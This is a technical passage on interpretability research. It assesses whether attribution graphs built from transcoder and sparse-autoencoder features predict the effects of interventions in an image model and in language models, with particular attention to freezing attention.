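In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built attribution graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], an open text-to-image model that processes image patches and prompt tokens in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. They froze attention and normalisation denominators to construct the graphs, but ran the ablations in the original model, where both could change in response.

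The test covered 86 graphs. In each one, the 30 features with the most influence on other features were ablated one at a time, and the change in the pre-activations of the other 29 was measured. The table compares the influence scores with the measured changes. It also gives the average share of the target feature's input that the graph traces to other features.

| Target feature | Graphs | Spearman correlation, mean (range) | Pearson correlation, mean (range) | Input traced to features (%) |
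|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image stream | 51 | 0.68 (0.35–0.90) | 0.77 (0.61–0.91) | 46 |
| Text stream | 35 | 0.55 (0.32–0.73) | 0.74 (0.37–0.93) | 84 |

The graphs for text features account for much more of the target's input, but their rank correlations are lower. A graph that accounts for more of a feature's input therefore does not necessarily predict interventions better.

The Pearson correlations are higher because a few pairs with strong influence dominate them, and the graphs predict those pairs well. Among pairs with weaker influence, those with similar scores can have measured effects that differ by a factor of ten or more, so the strongest connections are more reliable than the ordering of the rest.

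Mazur and colleagues describe the image result as comparable to the 0.72 for language models. The 0.04 gap can't be attributed to freeing attention alone, because they tested a different kind of model, used only the most influential features, and measured pre-activations, which excludes the effect of the target feature's own threshold. The 86 graphs also came from their case studies, not a random sample. The test can detect errors from attention, normalisation, the transcoder and thresholds at intermediate features, but combines them in one number.

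They also used the graphs to choose features to change during image generation, and annotators judged the results without knowing which images had been altered. Compared with changing the target feature alone, changing features chosen from the graph more often corrected the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. This is evidence that the graphs can guide useful interventions when attention isn't frozen, but it doesn't test the predicted effect sizes.

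### A test on long conversations

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tests edges between sparse autoencoder features in a Qwen language model. Each node represents a feature over a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. For each of the 40 strongest edges in a graph, the experiment adds a unit vector in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn, then measures the change in the target feature's pre-activation. Across 300 conversations and three kinds of autoencoder, there are 36,000 interventions.

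The edge's sign matched the effect's sign in nearly 100% of cases on average, and in at least 95% for every graph. The correlations between edge weights and effects were weaker and fell as conversations got longer. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* attributes the decline to higher-order effects that a linear estimate omits.

The experiment's design could also lower the correlations, even in a strictly linear network. An edge weight includes the source feature's activation, but the intervention always adds a vector of length 1. Suppose two features have activations of 1 and 5 in turns of ten tokens, and each has an average slope of 0.1 per token on the target. Their edge weights are 0.1 and 0.5, yet the intervention changes the target by 1 in both cases. Differences in turn length also cause a mismatch, because the edge weight is an average over tokens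 while the intervention's effect is a sum over them.

The features here don't replace any MLP layer, so routing through a transcoder can't cause errors. The test measures pre-activations, so the target's threshold doesn't affect the result either. The test therefore mainly checks the slope. Because the formula for the edge weights doesn't specify whether attention is held constant when the slope is calculated, the result can't show how well a graph with frozen attention predicts a network in which attention changes.

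### When the transcoder takes a shortcut

Cross-layer transcoders make one kind of mismatch more likely because their features can write directly to much later layers. Suppose a network computes an intermediate result from its input and then uses that result to compute the answer. A transcoder feature could write both the intermediate result and the answer directly from the input. The graph would then show direct connections from the input to both, but no edge from the intermediate result to the answer. It would therefore predict that removing the intermediate result leaves the answer unchanged, but removing it in the network would change the answer.

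*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem in a toy model of Boolean logic whose true computation is known. The transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step connections that produces the same output. The study, from a one-week research sprint, found that common penalties for using too many features can encourage such shortcuts. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

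On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that the per-layer graph contained a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misses any steps in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce one another. Suppressing an intermediate feature and checking the later ones could expose this omission, but testing whether the transcoder reproduces the MLP outputs on ordinary text could not.

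Arora and colleagues trace circuits through the network's own neurons, which avoids the mismatch because no transcoder is involved. Such a circuit can still mispredict the effect of an intervention because of the neurons' activation functions, attention or normalisation.

### Comparing fixed and free attention

A researcher can isolate the effect of attention by running the same intervention twice in the original network, once with attention fixed and once with it free to change. The difference between the two effects doesn't depend on the transcoder's accuracy, as long as both runs make the same change to the MLP outputs. No published study appears to have done this systematically for attribution graphs on an open language model.

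An intervention can have very different effects in the frozen and running models, as the multiple-choice question about World War II shows. Ameisen and colleagues found three features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seem to mark the correct option. Activating them on option C makes the model answer C. When they froze attention, the same activation did not change the answer, so they concluded that attention controls the answer. An experiment with attention frozen would therefore confirm a graph that gives these features no role in the choice, even though they affect the choice in the running model.

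Open tools make a larger comparison feasible. Hanna and colleagues built circuit-tracer to work with models of up to 14 billion parameters, and its default model class allows arbitrary interventions, including changes to attention. Constrained patching would suit the comparison better than iterative patching, the library's default, because it keeps the edited MLP outputs identical in both runs. Iterative patching would recompute features after attention had changed, so the edits could differ between the two runs.
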